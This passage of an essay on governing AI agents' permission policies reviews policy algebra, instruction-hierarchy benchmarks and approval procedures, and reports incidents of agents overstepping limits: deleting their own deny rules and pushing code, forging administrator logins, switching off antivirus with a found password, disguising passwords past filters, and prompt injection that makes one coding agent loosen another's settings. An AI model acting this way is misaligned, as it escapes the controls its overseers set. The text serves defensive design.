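The algebra addresses only the last term. If someone has labelled a confidential document as public, the system combines the policies correctly and still releases the document.

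The theorems also concern combining policies rather than replacing them. An agent that may rewrite the tenant's policy can submit a looser one, and the algebra will still combine it correctly with the others. Tripathi and colleagues leave policy updates to future work. For permission rules, comparing the old and new versions with a solver would address much of this problem.

They tested their system on 612 recorded task runs containing 1,936 actions, of which 842 violated a policy. It denied, held for approval or redirected 798 of these violations (94.8%). A simpler system that checked roles and lists of permitted tools caught 565 (67.1%). The simpler system also let delegation weaken the security profile in 31 of 188 cases, while theirs never did. They trace most kinds of failure in their system to wrong or missing information. It did worst on attempts to escape a restricted environment,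 catching only 34 of 43, because it had not classified every command. However, they chose the test cases, and the test measures conformity to their own rules.

### When a restriction does harm

Letting every agent write restrictions for a firm's whole tenant would be a mistake. A restriction cannot give its author new access, but it can remove permissions that other agents and people need to do their work.

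Suppose the support agent receives ten suspicious refund requests in an hour and writes a tenant rule that forbids all refunds. The rule passes every tighten-only check, but it also stops the finance fleet from paying refunds that the firm owes under signed settlements. An attacker who cannot steal money could therefore still block the firm's refunds by sending ten suspicious emails.

A restriction can also hide misconduct. The support agent might write a rule that nobody outside its fleet may read support records, citing customer privacy. An auditor then loses access to the records that would show the agent's doubtful refunds. A restriction can also block a safeguard. A fraud monitor may need to freeze accounts, so if another agent forbids all freezing, the stricter policy makes the firm less safe.

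The worst case is a rule that forbids everyone from changing the policy. Under deny-overrides, no new permit rule can restore access, and the forbid rule also binds the people who would normally delete it. The firm would need a form of access that does not depend on the policy, such as MemClaw's administrator key.

Lockouts also happen by accident. AWS gives the example of a photo-sharing service whose policy lets users view their own photos and other people's public ones. Someone rewrites the policy as three simpler rules, one of which forbids viewing private photos. The new version looks equivalent, but the forbid rule also stops owners from seeing their own private photos. Cedar Analysis reports that the new rules are less permissive, so a check that only rejects more permissive changes would have accepted the mistake.

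Tripathi and colleagues provide a rough measure of how much stricter control disrupts legitimate work. Their system interfered with 46 of 1,094 legitimate actions, compared with 23 under the simpler system, and the share of completed tasks fell from 90.7% to 86.9%. Their procedure for repairing a policy after a failed test can only add or strengthen rules. After enough failures, a firm using it would probably accumulate unnecessary restrictions, so it would also want a procedure for removing them.

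The solver that checks for loosening can also check for lockouts. Zelkova accepts boundary policies, which describe either the most or the least that a policy should allow. A firm could list the requests that must always succeed, such as the auditor's reading of refund records and a named manager's editing of the policy, and accept a change only if

```
must_allow ⊆ new ⊆ old
```

The right-hand side rejects any loosening, and the left-hand side rejects any restriction that blocks a listed request. Cedar Analysis already warns when a policy denies every request of a certain kind. That warning would catch a total ban on refunds, but not a rule that locks out only the auditor.

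A list of protected requests will always be incomplete, so an agent should still need enough rank to restrict others. For emergencies, the firm could let lower-ranked agents impose a restriction that expires after an hour unless a person renews it.

### Instructions that add a duty

The instruction rule "Copy every invoice to this address" could send a firm's invoices to a thief without changing the set of allowed requests. It grants no permission, because the finance agent can already send email, and it forbids nothing. A solver would therefore report the policies with and without the rule as equivalent.

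The idea of tightening is little help here. In the policy algebra, adding logging duties makes a policy stricter. A firm that treated all duties this way would count the invoice rule as a tightening and accept it from an author of any rank.

The rule may still conflict with another instruction, such as "Send customer documents only to the customer". No software reliably detects this conflict, so the model itself has to notice it and choose which instruction to follow. That choice depends on its training and on how clearly the text marks each rule's rank.

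### The instruction hierarchy

The standard approach dates from a 2024 paper by Wallace and colleagues at OpenAI. According to *Many-Tier Instruction Hierarchy in LLM Agents* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026), that paper ranked instructions by the kind of message they arrive in. System messages, in which the builder of an application sets the model's task, rank above the user's messages, which rank above text that tools return. OpenAI trained models to follow the higher-ranked instruction in a conflict. The approach treats prompt injection as a violation of rank, because it is an attempt to override the user's instructions with text from a tool.

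OpenAI's Model Spec, which describes how its models should behave, uses a finer ranking. Zhang and colleagues list its five levels, from highest to lowest, as root, system, developer, user and guideline. OpenAI's *Our approach to the Model Spec* explains that developers and users cannot override its hard rules, which have root or system authority. The model should therefore follow the hard rule when a user asks for help making a bomb. Defaults at the bottom are easier to override, so a user who asks for a comic insult should normally get one despite a general policy against abuse. In the October 2025 version, OpenAI (2025) tells the model to obey developers and users unless their instructions fall into specific categories that require a refusal or a safer answer.

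These levels distinguish OpenAI, the firm and the firm's users, but not one of the firm's agents from another. If the firm puts all its tenant rules in the developer's message, a rule from the administrator agent has the same authority as one from the operations agent. A rule's authority can also depend on how it reaches the model. An agent fetches MemClaw's keystones through a tool, so a model trained to distrust instructions in tool output might rank the keystones below the user's messages, although MemClaw is designed for them to rank above.

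### How often models follow the higher-ranked instruction

*IH-Benchmark* (McCauley, Kan and Martin, 2026), from the security company HiddenLayer, measured how well models obey the basic ranking. It tested 32 model configurations on 2,323 conflicts, five times each. In some tests, a system message set a rule, such as not using a certain word, and the user tried to get the model to break it. In others, the user gave the model an ordinary task, and a tool returned text, such as a support ticket, a product description or a file in a code project, that contained a contrary instruction.

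On average, models obeyed the system over the user in 84.6% of cases and the user over the tool in 69.6%. Overall scores ranged from 32.9% to 97.8%. Models passed more than 96% of the control tests, which contained no conflict, so most failures came from the conflicts and not from the difficulty of the tasks.

Compliance depended on the type of rule. Models complied 89.5% of the time when a system message forbade one particular tool, but only 53.2% when it forbade all tools. When planted text told them to close other customers' tickets, they refused in 94.0% of cases. They refused to disclose another ticket's details, the closest test to the invoice rule, in 86.8% of cases, but refused to misreport what they had read in only 45.4%. A compromised agent may therefore be more likely to give a colleague false information than to take an obviously forbidden action.

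Adding instructions to ignore attempts to override a system rule raised average compliance from 78.3% to 93.2%. When the system message also prescribed the exact refusal to give, average compliance fell to 85.0%, partly because the test then required that refusal as well. Detailed warnings about planted instructions in tool output raised average compliance from 63.4% to 76.2%, but Qwen 3 235B, the weakest model listed, stayed near 5%.

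A firm that ranks rules by how widely they apply and by their author's tier needs more than two or three ranks. Zhang and colleagues, at Johns Hopkins University, tested models on 853 tasks with up to 12 ranks. They labelled each instruction with a number and told the model that the lower number wins a conflict. In the coding tasks, one instruction might require indentation by two spaces, another by four and another by tabs. Each coding task had 12 such style instructions, of which 6 on average should have won. The model passed only if it followed every winning instruction and its program worked.

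The best model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, passed 42.7% of the tasks. Four other models appear in the detailed results of both studies:

| Model | System over user | User over tool output | Up to 12 ranks |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 98.3% | 97.2% | 39.4% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 93.1% | 100.0% | 33.2% |
| Grok 4.20 | 92.7% | 61.2% | 31.7% |
| Kimi K2.5 | 79.8% | 65.9% | 32.7% |

The last column looks worse partly because a model passes a task only if it follows every winning instruction. A model with a 90% chance of following each of six winning instructions, independently of the others, would follow all six only 53% of the time. Some of the tasks may also be faulty, though Zhang and colleagues estimate from human checks that a score of at least about 80% is achievable. Even so, Claude Opus 4.6 resisted every planted instruction in one study and failed two-thirds of the tasks in the other, so a good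 score with two ranks is weak evidence of good performance with twelve.

Models also scored 6.8 to 24.1 percentage points lower when the tasks had 12 ranks and up to 11 conflicts than when they had 6 ranks and no conflicts. Ranks and conflicts increased together, so the experiment does not show which caused the decline. GPT-5.4's score on the coding tasks rose from 15.5% with no reasoning to 60.9% with high reasoning.

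The most worrying result for anyone who wants to rank rules by number is that models sometimes produced different outcomes when the numbers changed but their order did not. Zhang and colleagues shifted the numbers by up to three in either direction, which left the correct answers the same. For five of six models, the outcome changed on at least 8% of the coding tasks, and for GPT-5.4 on 16.4%. Some of this may be ordinary variation between runs, but a program that compares 91 with 88 would get the same answer every time.

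Both studies used models from early 2026 or before, and newer models may do better. *Navigating Epistemic Parity in LLM Agents* (October 2026) still calls conflicts among many ranks unsolved, but it relies on Zhang and colleagues' results rather than new measurements.

### Guarantees that carry over to instruction rules

Software can still control who writes an instruction and which agents receive it, as MemClaw does with keystones. It can also label each instruction with its author's rank. Only the software should be able to set these labels, since Zhang and colleagues warn that an attacker could mark a malicious instruction as highly ranked. Their tests assumed accurate labels and included no disguised attacks, so real systems could do worse.

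The guarantees about combining permission rules do not extend to instructions given to a model. In a tighten-only system, a lower-ranked permission rule can never widen what a higher-ranked one allows, no matter how many rules are added or how they are worded. But each added instruction might change the model's behaviour in unintended ways. No solver can show that a new instruction leaves the old ones in force, and a model that resolves a conflict correctly once may fail on the same conflict later.

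A firm can regain some certainty by resolving conflicts before the model sees them. If every instruction about the refund date has the same label, software can pass only the highest-ranked one to the model, as Claude Code picks one value for an ordinary setting. This works for questions the firm has anticipated, but it would not have removed the invoice rule, because no higher-ranked rule was likely to have the same label.

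For that rule, the firm needs a permission rule where email leaves the system. If the gateway lets the finance agent send invoices only to addresses in the customer's record, the agent cannot copy them to the thief, even if it decides it should. The firm would also have to stop the agent from adding the thief's address to the record.

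## Agents that change the rules that bind them

In recorded cases, agents have removed restrictions because the restrictions blocked their assigned tasks, or because they followed instructions planted by an attacker. In other cases, a person requested or accepted a change without realising what it permitted. Most of the evidence is single incidents and researchers' demonstrations, and much of it comes from companies that sell protection against the problem.

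### Removing an obstacle to the task

George Kurtz, chief executive of the security company CrowdStrike, described the best-known case in a keynote at the RSA security conference in March 2026. According to VentureBeat (2026), an AI agent belonging to the chief executive of a Fortune 50 company lacked the permission it needed to fix a problem, so it rewrote the company's security policy to remove the restriction. No attacker had compromised the agent. Every identity check passed, and the company noticed the change by accident.

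The press reports do not name the company or the agent, or explain what the restriction was. CrowdStrike sells software that monitors agents, and according to the conference listing, RSA Conference's *The Crash Test is Over* (2026), the talk would offer a framework for deploying them. The reports also differ. SiliconANGLE's *AI agents are about to overtake cybersecurity* (2026) says that a company gave an agent its security policy and the agent promptly rewrote it to get around the guardrails, but does not mention a blocked task. Both reports rely on Kurtz, and no independent account is known.

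If VentureBeat's version is right, the agent lacked permission to fix the problem but could edit the policy that prevented the fix. An identity check cannot catch this, and a rank check might not either, since the agent evidently had enough authority to edit the policy. The self-limit condition would have blocked the change because the agent was loosening a rule that bound it.

Vuppala describes a smaller case in *A verified user doesn’t give an AI agent unlimited authority*. His team was testing an agent that files requests for access to company systems. A tester mentioned that the owner of a dashboard was away and the deadline was the next day. The agent skipped the request and tried to grant the access directly. This is one developer's unverified account, and the agent was trying to change someone else's permissions, not its own.

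Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes similar incidents from the company's internal log. One agent got an authentication error and searched configuration files for other credentials. Another, whose deployment had failed a preliminary check, retried with an option that skips the check. These agents bypassed a control without rewriting it, but for the same reason, to finish the task.

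Anthropic calls this overeager behaviour, in which the agent understands the user's goal and tries to help, but does more than the user would approve. It lists three other reasons for dangerous actions: honest mistakes, prompt injection, and a misaligned model that pursues its own goal. Anthropic says it does not currently see the last in practice, though it is judging its own models.

### Claude Code's deny list

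*Claude Code's Helpful Escalation of Privileges* (Bosch, 2026) describes how an agent deleted its own rules. Bosch was using Claude Code to prepare changes to two open-source projects and wanted to review everything before it left his computer. He had told Claude Code to block web access and `git push`, the command that uploads changes, and Claude Code had written these deny rules into its own settings file.

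When Bosch was ready to upload, Claude Code told him to approve the command when prompted. No prompt appeared, because a deny rule blocks an action outright. Bosch replied that he needed to know how to change the settings, "or just do the bash to give you full permission right now". Claude Code deleted the two rules against uploading and told him he would now get a prompt. It immediately ran the upload commands for both projects, and afterwards offered to restore his original settings.

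Bosch's message can be read as a question about how to change the settings or as an order to change them. As an order, it authorised even more than Claude Code went on to do. But Bosch had set up the rules to keep control of what he uploaded, and he did not expect Claude Code to delete them and start uploading in a single step. Claude Code removed an obstacle after Bosch had arguably asked for the change without seeing its consequences.

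The deletion was possible because Claude Code could edit its deny list with the same tool it used for source code. Bosch cites two earlier GitHub reports from users who had deliberately tested this weakness. In November 2025, a Mac user reported that Claude Code got past read-only file permissions, root ownership, a sandbox and deny rules. According to Bosch, Anthropic closed that report and locked the discussion. A second user reported similar behaviour on Linux in January 2026, and that report was still open when Bosch wrote.

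Claude Code now has more protection. Anthropic's documentation lists protected paths, files and folders where most modes never automatically approve the agent's changes. These include Claude Code's own settings folder, according to the vendor guide *claude --dangerously-skip-permissions (2026)* (Morph, 2026). In auto mode, now the default for interactive sessions, a second model called the classifier reviews risky actions in place of the user. Its default rules block changes to the agent's own permission configuration.

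The main exception is bypass mode, which turns off nearly all prompts. Anthropic says that deny rules still apply in this mode, but the agent can write to protected paths without asking. It could therefore delete a deny rule unless the firm protected the rule with another rule or kept it in a file the agent cannot write to.

The new protections might not have helped Bosch. With manual approval, he would have seen a prompt before Claude Code edited its settings, but he was frustrated and might well have approved the edit. In auto mode, the classifier would have had to decide whether he had authorised it. Anthropic instructs the classifier to treat "can we fix this?" as a question, not an order, but Bosch's sentence was arguably both. In most of the failures that Anthropic examined, the classifier identified the danger but mistook something the user had said for consent. A phrase like "full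 permission" could cause this mistake.

### Changes that people accept without seeing their effect

Approval prompts protect a firm only if people read and understand them. Anthropic reports that Claude Code users accept 93% of the prompts they see. Most of those requests are probably harmless, so the figure does not show how many of them users should have refused. But Anthropic also says that people who see many prompts stop paying close attention, which is partly why it built auto mode.

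People may also grant broad permissions in advance. UpGuard (2026), a security company, collected 18,470 Claude Code permission files that developers had put on GitHub. It found developers giving the agent extensive rights to download from the web and to read, write and delete files without asking. Developers who publish these files may be less careful than others, so the collection does not show what is typical.

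A permission can be much broader than it looks. For example, a rule that lets an agent run any Python script lets it do almost anything the user's account can do, which may include editing the agent's settings. Claude Code therefore drops rules of this kind when it enters auto mode. Anthropic calls this a best-effort measure, because no list of dangerous rules can be complete.

Corgea, another security company, describes a flaw in which a settings file inside a downloaded project could put Claude Code into bypass mode when the user first opened the project, without the user granting permission. Claude Code then skipped the dialog that asks whether the user trusts the project. Anthropic has fixed the flaw, and its documentation says that settings files inside a project can no longer select bypass mode or auto mode.

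### Following planted text

The project's author wrote the loosened rule in Corgea's case, but an attacker can also use prompt injection to make the agent write one. Johann Rehberger, a security researcher who publishes as Embrace The Red, demonstrated this in 2025 with GitHub Copilot, a coding agent in Microsoft's VS Code editor.

Embrace The Red's *GitHub Copilot* explains that Copilot could create and change files in a project without approval, and that it saved its edits before showing them to the developer. One of those files held the project's settings, including an experimental option to turn off all confirmations. Text planted in a source file or web page could make Copilot turn on that option and then run commands on the developer's computer. Being able to edit project files therefore let Copilot do nearly anything the developer could do.

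Rehberger reported the flaw to Microsoft in June 2025. Microsoft replied that it was already tracking the problem, and it released a fix in August. Wiz's *CVE-2025-53773* rates its severity as high, with a score of 7.8. At least one other researcher reported the same flaw, and another seems to have found it in parallel, so it was probably not hard to discover. Rehberger has found similar weaknesses in other coding agents, including AWS's Kiro and Amp. All of these are researchers' demonstrations, not known attacks.

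A more resistant model would reduce the risk but not remove it. The Stack reports that Michael Stepankin, a researcher at GitHub, tested Copilot's chat extension and found that Claude Sonnet 4 resisted planted text better than the other models he tried, but he could still trick it reliably. He concluded that, for now, developers need to keep monitoring what the model does. The option in Rehberger's demonstration removed the confirmations that let them do this.

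After reports like Rehberger's, vendors began requiring the user's permission before an agent could change its own configuration. But developers often use several agents on the same project, and each agent keeps settings or instructions in files there. In Embrace The Red's *Cross-Agent Privilege Escalation*, Rehberger showed that planted text could make Copilot change Claude Code's configuration. The next time the developer used Claude Code, it would run the attacker's code. Claude Code could then loosen Copilot's settings.

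Microsoft told Rehberger that the issue was not severe enough to fix immediately, though it might look into better protection. Willison (2025), in *Cross-Agent Privilege Escalation*, commented that sensibly designed agents had locked down their own settings, but that running several agents together brought the problem back. It remained six months later, when Kaplan (2026), in *Privilege Escalation via Confused Deputies in Coding Agents*, found that Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex generally refused to weaken their own settings but would rewrite each other's.

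The vendors' fixes apply something like the self-limit condition to one product at a time. Rehberger's attack gets past them because Copilot loosens Claude Code's rules rather than its own. The subset condition would block the change, since Copilot needs approval to run commands and would be letting Claude Code run them without it. But applying that condition requires software with access to both agents' permissions, and two competing products in one folder do not normally share a decision point.

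Claude Code has since gained some protection in one direction. Morph's list of protected paths includes the folder for a project's VS Code settings, so in most modes Claude Code no longer changes it without review.

### What researchers have measured

Incidents cannot show how often agents try to change their restrictions, because nobody counts the times an agent stopped at a restriction. Experiments could measure this, but the published ones report few numbers.

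Irregular's *Emergent Cyber Behavior* (March 2026) describes the closest tests. Irregular, a security company that evaluates models for AI developers, built a working network for a fictional company called MegaCorp and gave agents routine jobs there. According to the Irish Examiner's *Exploit every vulnerability*, the agents used publicly available models from Google, X, OpenAI and Anthropic. In each job the agents ran into a security control, and none of their standing instructions mentioned security.

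| Task | Obstacle | Encouragement to persist | What some agents did |
|---|---|---|---|
| Find a fact in the company's internal wiki | The document was restricted to administrators | Do not take no for an answer | Forged an administrator's login |
| Save a file on a backup server | Antivirus software blocked the file | Do not accept errors for any reason | Turned off the antivirus software |
| Write a social media post from a technical document | A filter blocked posts that contained passwords | Never stop before the post is out | Disguised the password to get it past the filter |

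Only the backup test involved an agent switching off a control on its own actions. In the other two, the control stayed in place and the agents worked around it.

A user who was posing as a colleague or had malicious intentions asked the backup agent to download a file, which was malware. The request didn't mention the antivirus software, but the agent tried to turn it off from its own account, which lacked the necessary rights. The agent then searched the scripts on the server, found an administrator's password in one of them and used it to turn off the software.

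Irregular does not report how many times it ran each test, how often the agents misbehaved, or any results for individual models. Its summary refers to "a meaningful fraction of runs". The full report adds that the backup agent was very likely to refuse once the antivirus software had blocked the file, and that the agents in the social media test refused in most runs. These descriptions would fit a misbehaviour rate of 2% or 30%.

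The rates probably depend heavily on the instructions. In the wiki test, Irregular told the lead agent to be "ruthless" about requirements and to have its assistants work creatively around obstacles. When an assistant reported that it had no access to the document, the lead agent ordered it to use every exploit it could find. No person had written that order, but it is unsurprising given those instructions. Irregular says that developers commonly use such wording because it helps agents complete tasks. It did not repeat the tests with neutral wording, so nobody can tell how much of the behaviour the wording caused.

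Irregular identifies three other contributing factors. Agents were more likely to attack a system if they could run any code or command. They also got ideas from some error messages, such as an access-denied page that mentioned the software's known security problems. And two agents could push each other further towards an attack when one had been told not to give up and the other kept being refused.

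When the classifier in Anthropic's auto mode blocks an action, the agent receives a message telling it to find a safer method and not to try to get around the block. After three refusals in a row, or 20 in total, the agent has to stop and ask a person. A comparison between this message and Irregular's "don't accept errors" would be informative, but neither company reports one.

The 17% that Anthropic reports for auto mode is how often its classifier fails to block an overeager action that an agent has attempted, not how often agents attempt one. Anthropic collected 52 such actions from its employees' real sessions and tested whether the classifier would have blocked them. It missed about nine. With so few cases, a 95% confidence interval runs from roughly 9% to 30%. Anthropic does not break down the 52 actions by type, so it is unclear whether any of them was a change to the agent's own permissions.

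Anthropic refers readers to the system card for Claude Opus 4.6, the safety report published with that model, for more on overeager behaviour. The company's article on auto mode gives no rate for this behaviour. None of these accounts gives firms a figure for how often their agents will try to edit their own rules.

### Faulty settings or a tendency to remove restrictions

Many of these cases look like ordinary configuration faults. Copilot and Claude Code could write to the files that restricted them, and somebody had left an administrator's password in a script on Irregular's backup server. Security engineers have known for decades that a program should not be able to edit its own permissions. Microsoft fixed the Copilot flaw without changing how any model reasons. The prompt injection cases are also not evidence of what agents do when left alone, because an attacker supplied the goal.

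Irregular argues instead that its results point to "a structural dynamic rather than an isolated failure mode". Agents are useful because they have broad access to tools, persist through errors and choose their own methods, and the same qualities lead them to get around controls. An agent that can install a missing program to finish a job may treat a missing permission as the same kind of problem. It can do this without wanting power or independence. Bosch's agent offered to restore his rules once the upload was done, which it would be unlikely to do if it were trying to escape them.

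I think the two explanations mostly answer different questions.

In Irregular's backup test, the agent tried to turn off the antivirus software and failed because its account was set up correctly. It succeeded on the second attempt only because it found the password. If Irregular had stored that password properly, the agent would still have tried to turn off the software but would have done no damage. The bad configuration therefore explains only why the agent succeeded, and a tendency would explain why it tried.

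This difference affects which cases become public, because a failed attempt leaves an error message in a log that few people read, while a successful one can make the news. Public incidents therefore come mostly from badly configured systems. A collection of them will make bad configuration look like the whole explanation, even if agents make many failed attempts on well-configured systems.

Defense One (2026) reports that in tests by the AI Security Institute, a British government body, agents took unsanctioned action against real people and organisations. The agents had internet access and permission to disregard some security features, and in one test the researchers had told the model to compromise a target. The results show that agents can go beyond what their operators sanctioned, but they are weaker evidence about an agent that is paying refunds or tidying up code.

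So far, the evidence supports the fairly narrow claim that some agents, when strongly encouraged to persist, try to disable controls that nobody told them to touch. It is less clear whether they do so under neutral instructions, because Bosch had just demanded a change and the reports of Kurtz's talk do not include the instructions given to the Fortune 50 company's agent.

An experiment could separate the explanations by counting attempts instead of successes. Researchers would give agents a task that a rule blocks, along with a policy file that looks editable but has no effect. One group would have instructions to persist, a second would have neutral instructions, and a third would have instructions to stop and report any restriction. A fourth group would face an obstacle that is not a restriction, such as a missing program.

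If attempts to edit the policy almost disappeared under neutral instructions, the operator's wording would be the main cause, and firms could largely prevent the problem by rewording their instructions. Continued attempts under neutral instructions, especially after an order to stop, would be good evidence that agents have a tendency to edit the policy. Repeating the test on successive models would show whether this tendency grows with capability or training reduces it. Researchers would also need to vary the kind of restriction, since Kaplan's agents protected their own settings but not each other's.

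The experiment would need many runs, because even if no agent tries to edit the policy in n runs, the true rate could be as high as about 3/n, at 95% confidence. After 300 such runs, researchers could rule out only rates above roughly 1%. At a 1% rate, a firm whose agents run into 10,000 restrictions a month would see about 100 attempts a month.

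## Protecting the policy and approving changes to it

Where a firm stores its policy matters because an agent cannot edit its own rules if it has no access to them. But policies also have to change, and an agent that runs into a bad rule every day may be the first to notice it. The firm therefore needs a way for agents to suggest changes without being able to enact them.

### Four places to keep a policy

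The table compares four places by what an agent that can run commands on its own computer could still alter.

| Where the policy is | What the agent can still alter |
|---|---|
| In the prompt | It needs to alter nothing, because it can disregard the rule |
| In a file the agent can write | The rules themselves |
| In a protected file on the same machine | The rules, if it obtains administrator rights |
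| In a separate service | Its own tools, and sometimes the facts that the rules depend on |

A prompt is the weakest place to put a policy because nothing stops the agent from acting against it. In *Runtime Governance for AI Agents*, Kaptein, Khan and Podstavnychy (2026) argue that prompts make violations less likely but do not count as enforcement. Kaptein and Khan are affiliated with Kyvvu, which develops software for enforcing agent policies. The argument also applies to MemClaw's keystones, which reach the agent as part of a prompt.

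Software can enforce permission rules stored in a file, but this helps little if the agent can write to the file. Bosch's agent deleted its own deny rules by editing such a file.

Rampart, a tool that checks agents' commands before they run, tries to protect such a file with a default rule called `block-self-modification`. The rule blocks any command that contains certain text, such as `rampart allow`, even if the agent wraps it in another command. Rampart also blocks the agent's file-editing tools from writing to its settings folder, and it looks for several common ways of redirecting a command's output there.

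A list of forbidden phrases is bound to have gaps. For example, a command that copies a prepared file into the settings folder contains none of the phrases in the published rule, although another rule might catch it. Rampart therefore recommends running its software under a separate user account that owns the policy files and the logs. The operating system then denies the agent access, however it words its command.

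This protection fails if the agent has administrator rights or finds a password that grants them, as the agent in Irregular's backup test did. Users can also weaken it by writing custom policies that override the default rule, which Rampart warns them not to do.

### Checking that the agent is still the same

An agent can also change its own prompt or tools without changing the policy. Kaptein and colleagues propose detecting this with a hash, a short code computed from a file that changes if the file does. When the firm registers an agent, the policy engine stores a hash of the agent's definition, including its prompts and tools. The engine recomputes the hash at the start of each task and blocks the agent if the hash has changed.

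Legitimate changes require a new registration, so an agent that can register itself can get around the check. The check also misses changes made after a task has started. A firm could also apply the check to its policy file, but that would not have stopped Bosch's agent, which deleted the rules and started uploading in the same session. The hash doesn't cover everything that affects an agent's behaviour, either. Kaptein and colleagues describe an agent that writes a small program to send emails without using the email tool that the firm controls. Their paper is conceptual and reports no experiments.

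### Keeping the policy and the keys on another host

*aiAuthZ* (Kodathala, 2026) describes a gateway that runs on a separate computer, which also holds the policy, the users' keys and the audit log. The agent has no credentials for that computer.

Suppose an employee asks the support agent to handle a ticket. The ticket contains a forged note in which the firm's owner orders a $4,800 refund.

1. **Identity check.** The employee's software signs the request with a secret key. The signature covers the user, the session, a hash of the message, the time and a number that can be used only once. The gateway rejects messages that are more than 300 seconds old, have a false signature or reuse a number. Each tool call must then cite the latest verified message, so the refund request carries the employee's authority, whatever the ticket claims.
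2. **Role gate.** The policy lists which roles may use each tool. If only owners may pay refunds, the gateway refuses the call. By default, it also refuses any tool that the policy does not mention.
3. **Argument rules.** If employees may pay refunds, the gateway checks the details of the call. The paper describes rules for file paths, web addresses, recipients and the size of written files, but none for amounts, so the firm would have to add its $500 limit. The gateway also limits how often agents may use each tool.
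4. **Audit.** Each log entry includes a hash of the one before it. Editing or deleting an entry therefore breaks the chain.
5. **Receipt.** For each accepted message, the gateway issues a signed QR code that someone can verify later, even from a screenshot.

Kodathala tested 15 language models on eight attacks adapted from a study of real agents. Each model faced each attack five times, and a single dangerous tool call in any of the five runs counted as an attempt. One model refused all eight attacks, while the weakest of those that completed the test refused 38%. The gateway blocked every dangerous call. Kodathala acknowledges that this follows directly from the policy, which reserved the tools for owners, because the caller was never an owner. The result is still useful because it shows that the blocking did not depend on the model.

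A second test shows more clearly what the identity check adds. The complete design blocked all nine attacks, but a version that checked only the arguments blocked four. In the other five, someone posed as an authorised user and asked for an ordinary action. Kodathala wrote the simpler version himself to imitate a rival design, so the test does not measure the rival product.

The third test used simulated banking tasks with planted instructions. The gateway blocked seven calls that served the attacker, but neither of the two models had completed an attack without the gateway, so it did not reduce the number of successful attacks. It also blocked a legitimate payment to a new recipient, which lowered the task completion rate in runs without an attack from 100% to 80%.

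Decisions took at most 0.03 milliseconds. A typical trip across a network takes much longer, so the figure probably excludes the time needed to reach the other computer.

The gateway controls only the calls that pass through it. When Kodathala left the built-in tools switched on in two agent programs, the model used those tools and never called the gateway. His strongest remedy is to keep passwords and other secrets on the gateway, which adds them to a call only after approving it, so an agent that bypasses the gateway doesn't have them.

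Kodathala lists other limits. If an owner asks the agent to read a message in which an attacker has planted text, the attacker can still use the owner's authority, within whatever argument rules apply. Several permitted calls can add up to a harmful result. Someone with full control of the log could rewrite the whole chain, unless the firm regularly stores the latest hash elsewhere.

The paper leaves policy changes to an administrator and describes no procedure for reviewing them. A policy for one user overrides the policy for the whole workspace, so anyone who can write user policies may be able to loosen the workspace's rules. Moving the policy to another computer stops the agent from editing it, but the firm still has to decide whose edits to accept.

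### Letting agents propose changes

A firm can let agents propose policy changes without giving them the key needed to edit the live policy. Suppose the support agent notices that customers the firm charged twice wait days for refunds just above $500. It could propose letting agents pay refunds of up to $800 without a manager's approval if the billing system confirms a duplicate charge.

The agent drafts the rule and submits it with the cases that prompted it and a sentence explaining its purpose. The service adds the agent's identity and a list of what the agent had recently read, so a reviewer can see whether the change came from a customer's email.

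**Comparison.** A solver compares the draft with the current policy and reports that the draft is more permissive. If the agent left out the condition about duplicate charges, the solver might report, as an example, that the draft would newly allow a $700 refund to a customer charged only once.

The service tests the draft on the last three months of refund requests. Of these, 120 were between $500 and $800, but only 30 involved a duplicate charge. The faulty draft would have allowed all 120. After the agent corrects it, the draft allows 30, including two that a manager had refused, which deserve a careful look. The test cannot show how people will behave under the new rule. Once customers learn of the $800 limit, more of them may claim to have been charged twice.

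Changes to the policy should be approved by a person who is not subject to the rule being changed and has no stake in loosening it. A financial controller who does not pay refunds would be a better choice than a support manager whose bonus depends on short waiting times, and would also satisfy Clark and Wilson's rule. The approval should apply only to the exact text the controller read, which the service can identify by its hash. If another change takes effect first, the service has to repeat the comparison, because two changes that are harmless separately may be harmful together.

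Kaptein and colleagues recommend first running a new policy so that its decisions are recorded but not enforced. During this stage, the old refund limit still applies, and the firm sees which refunds the new rule would have allowed. The firm could then give the new rule to one support agent for a week before the others. An urgent restriction should skip these stages, because a partial release would leave some agents unrestricted.

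The service logs both versions of the policy, the proposing agent, the test results and the approver. It also logs which version was in force at each later decision, so an auditor can work out why a particular refund went through.

**Rollback.** If the new rule leads to bad refunds, the firm restores the old one. This makes the policy stricter, so software could do it automatically when refunds exceed a set total. But undoing a restriction loosens the policy and should need the same approval as any other loosening. Otherwise, an agent could remove a new safeguard by reporting that it causes problems. A rollback does not recover money the firm has already paid out.

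The procedure is weaker for instruction rules because no solver can reliably compare two English sentences. The firm would have to try the new instruction on test conversations and depend more on the approver's judgement.

### GitLab's owners and reviewers

GitLab, which makes software for storing and developing code, publishes its procedure for changing the instruction files that coding agents read. Every change requires approval from a person responsible for those files. GitLab says it is cautious because a mistake affects every contributor's agent at once and changes are not rolled out gradually.

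Software drafts some of these instructions each week from GitLab's documentation, but it is not allowed to put them into force. An AI reviewer checks each draft first, then people from the team that owns the documentation compare it with the source. Any edit to a file after its owner has approved it cancels the approval. GitLab treats the prompt that controls the drafting software as the riskiest file in the folder, because an error in it can affect every draft.

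Software does not enforce all of this. For some files, the system requires only the documentation team's approval, and the author has to request the other approval separately. An agent that could merge changes might therefore skip the second approval, and the system would not stop it.

GitLab's *Prompts are Process* assigns owners according to how widely a prompt or agent will be used:

| Use | Owner |
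|---|---|
| One code repository | The repository's maintainers |
| One department | The department's head, with a colleague who maintains the shared version |
| The whole company | A suitable central department |

At GitLab, anyone may build an agent for their own use, but sharing it more widely requires the owner's agreement. This resembles MemClaw's division between rules for oneself and rules for others, except that at GitLab a person approves the wider sharing.

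At GitLab, owners usually work in the area their decisions affect. For example, a head of sales approves the prompts that shape how the sales department works. This suits GitLab, which mainly wants consistent processes and someone accountable for them, but a rule that limits payments needs an approver who is further removed from the work it affects.

The tools do not always enforce these boundaries. According to GitLab's *Governance posture*, repositories can require approval from the right reviewer, and the workplace AI product Glean can limit an agent to one department. Claude cannot keep a shared skill within a department, so GitLab relies on the owner to do so. GitLab publishes no figures on how many faulty changes its reviewers catch.

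### Approval by two people

NIST's catalogue of security controls, Special Publication 800-53, covers most of the procedure above. Its controls apply to any important configuration, though the catalogue does not deal specifically with agents that write policies.

| Control | What it requires | Application to the refund rule |
|---|---|---|
| CM-3, configuration change control | Review, approve and record changes | The controller decides on the proposal and the service logs it |
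| CM-3(2), testing | Test changes before finishing their implementation | The service tests the draft on past refunds |
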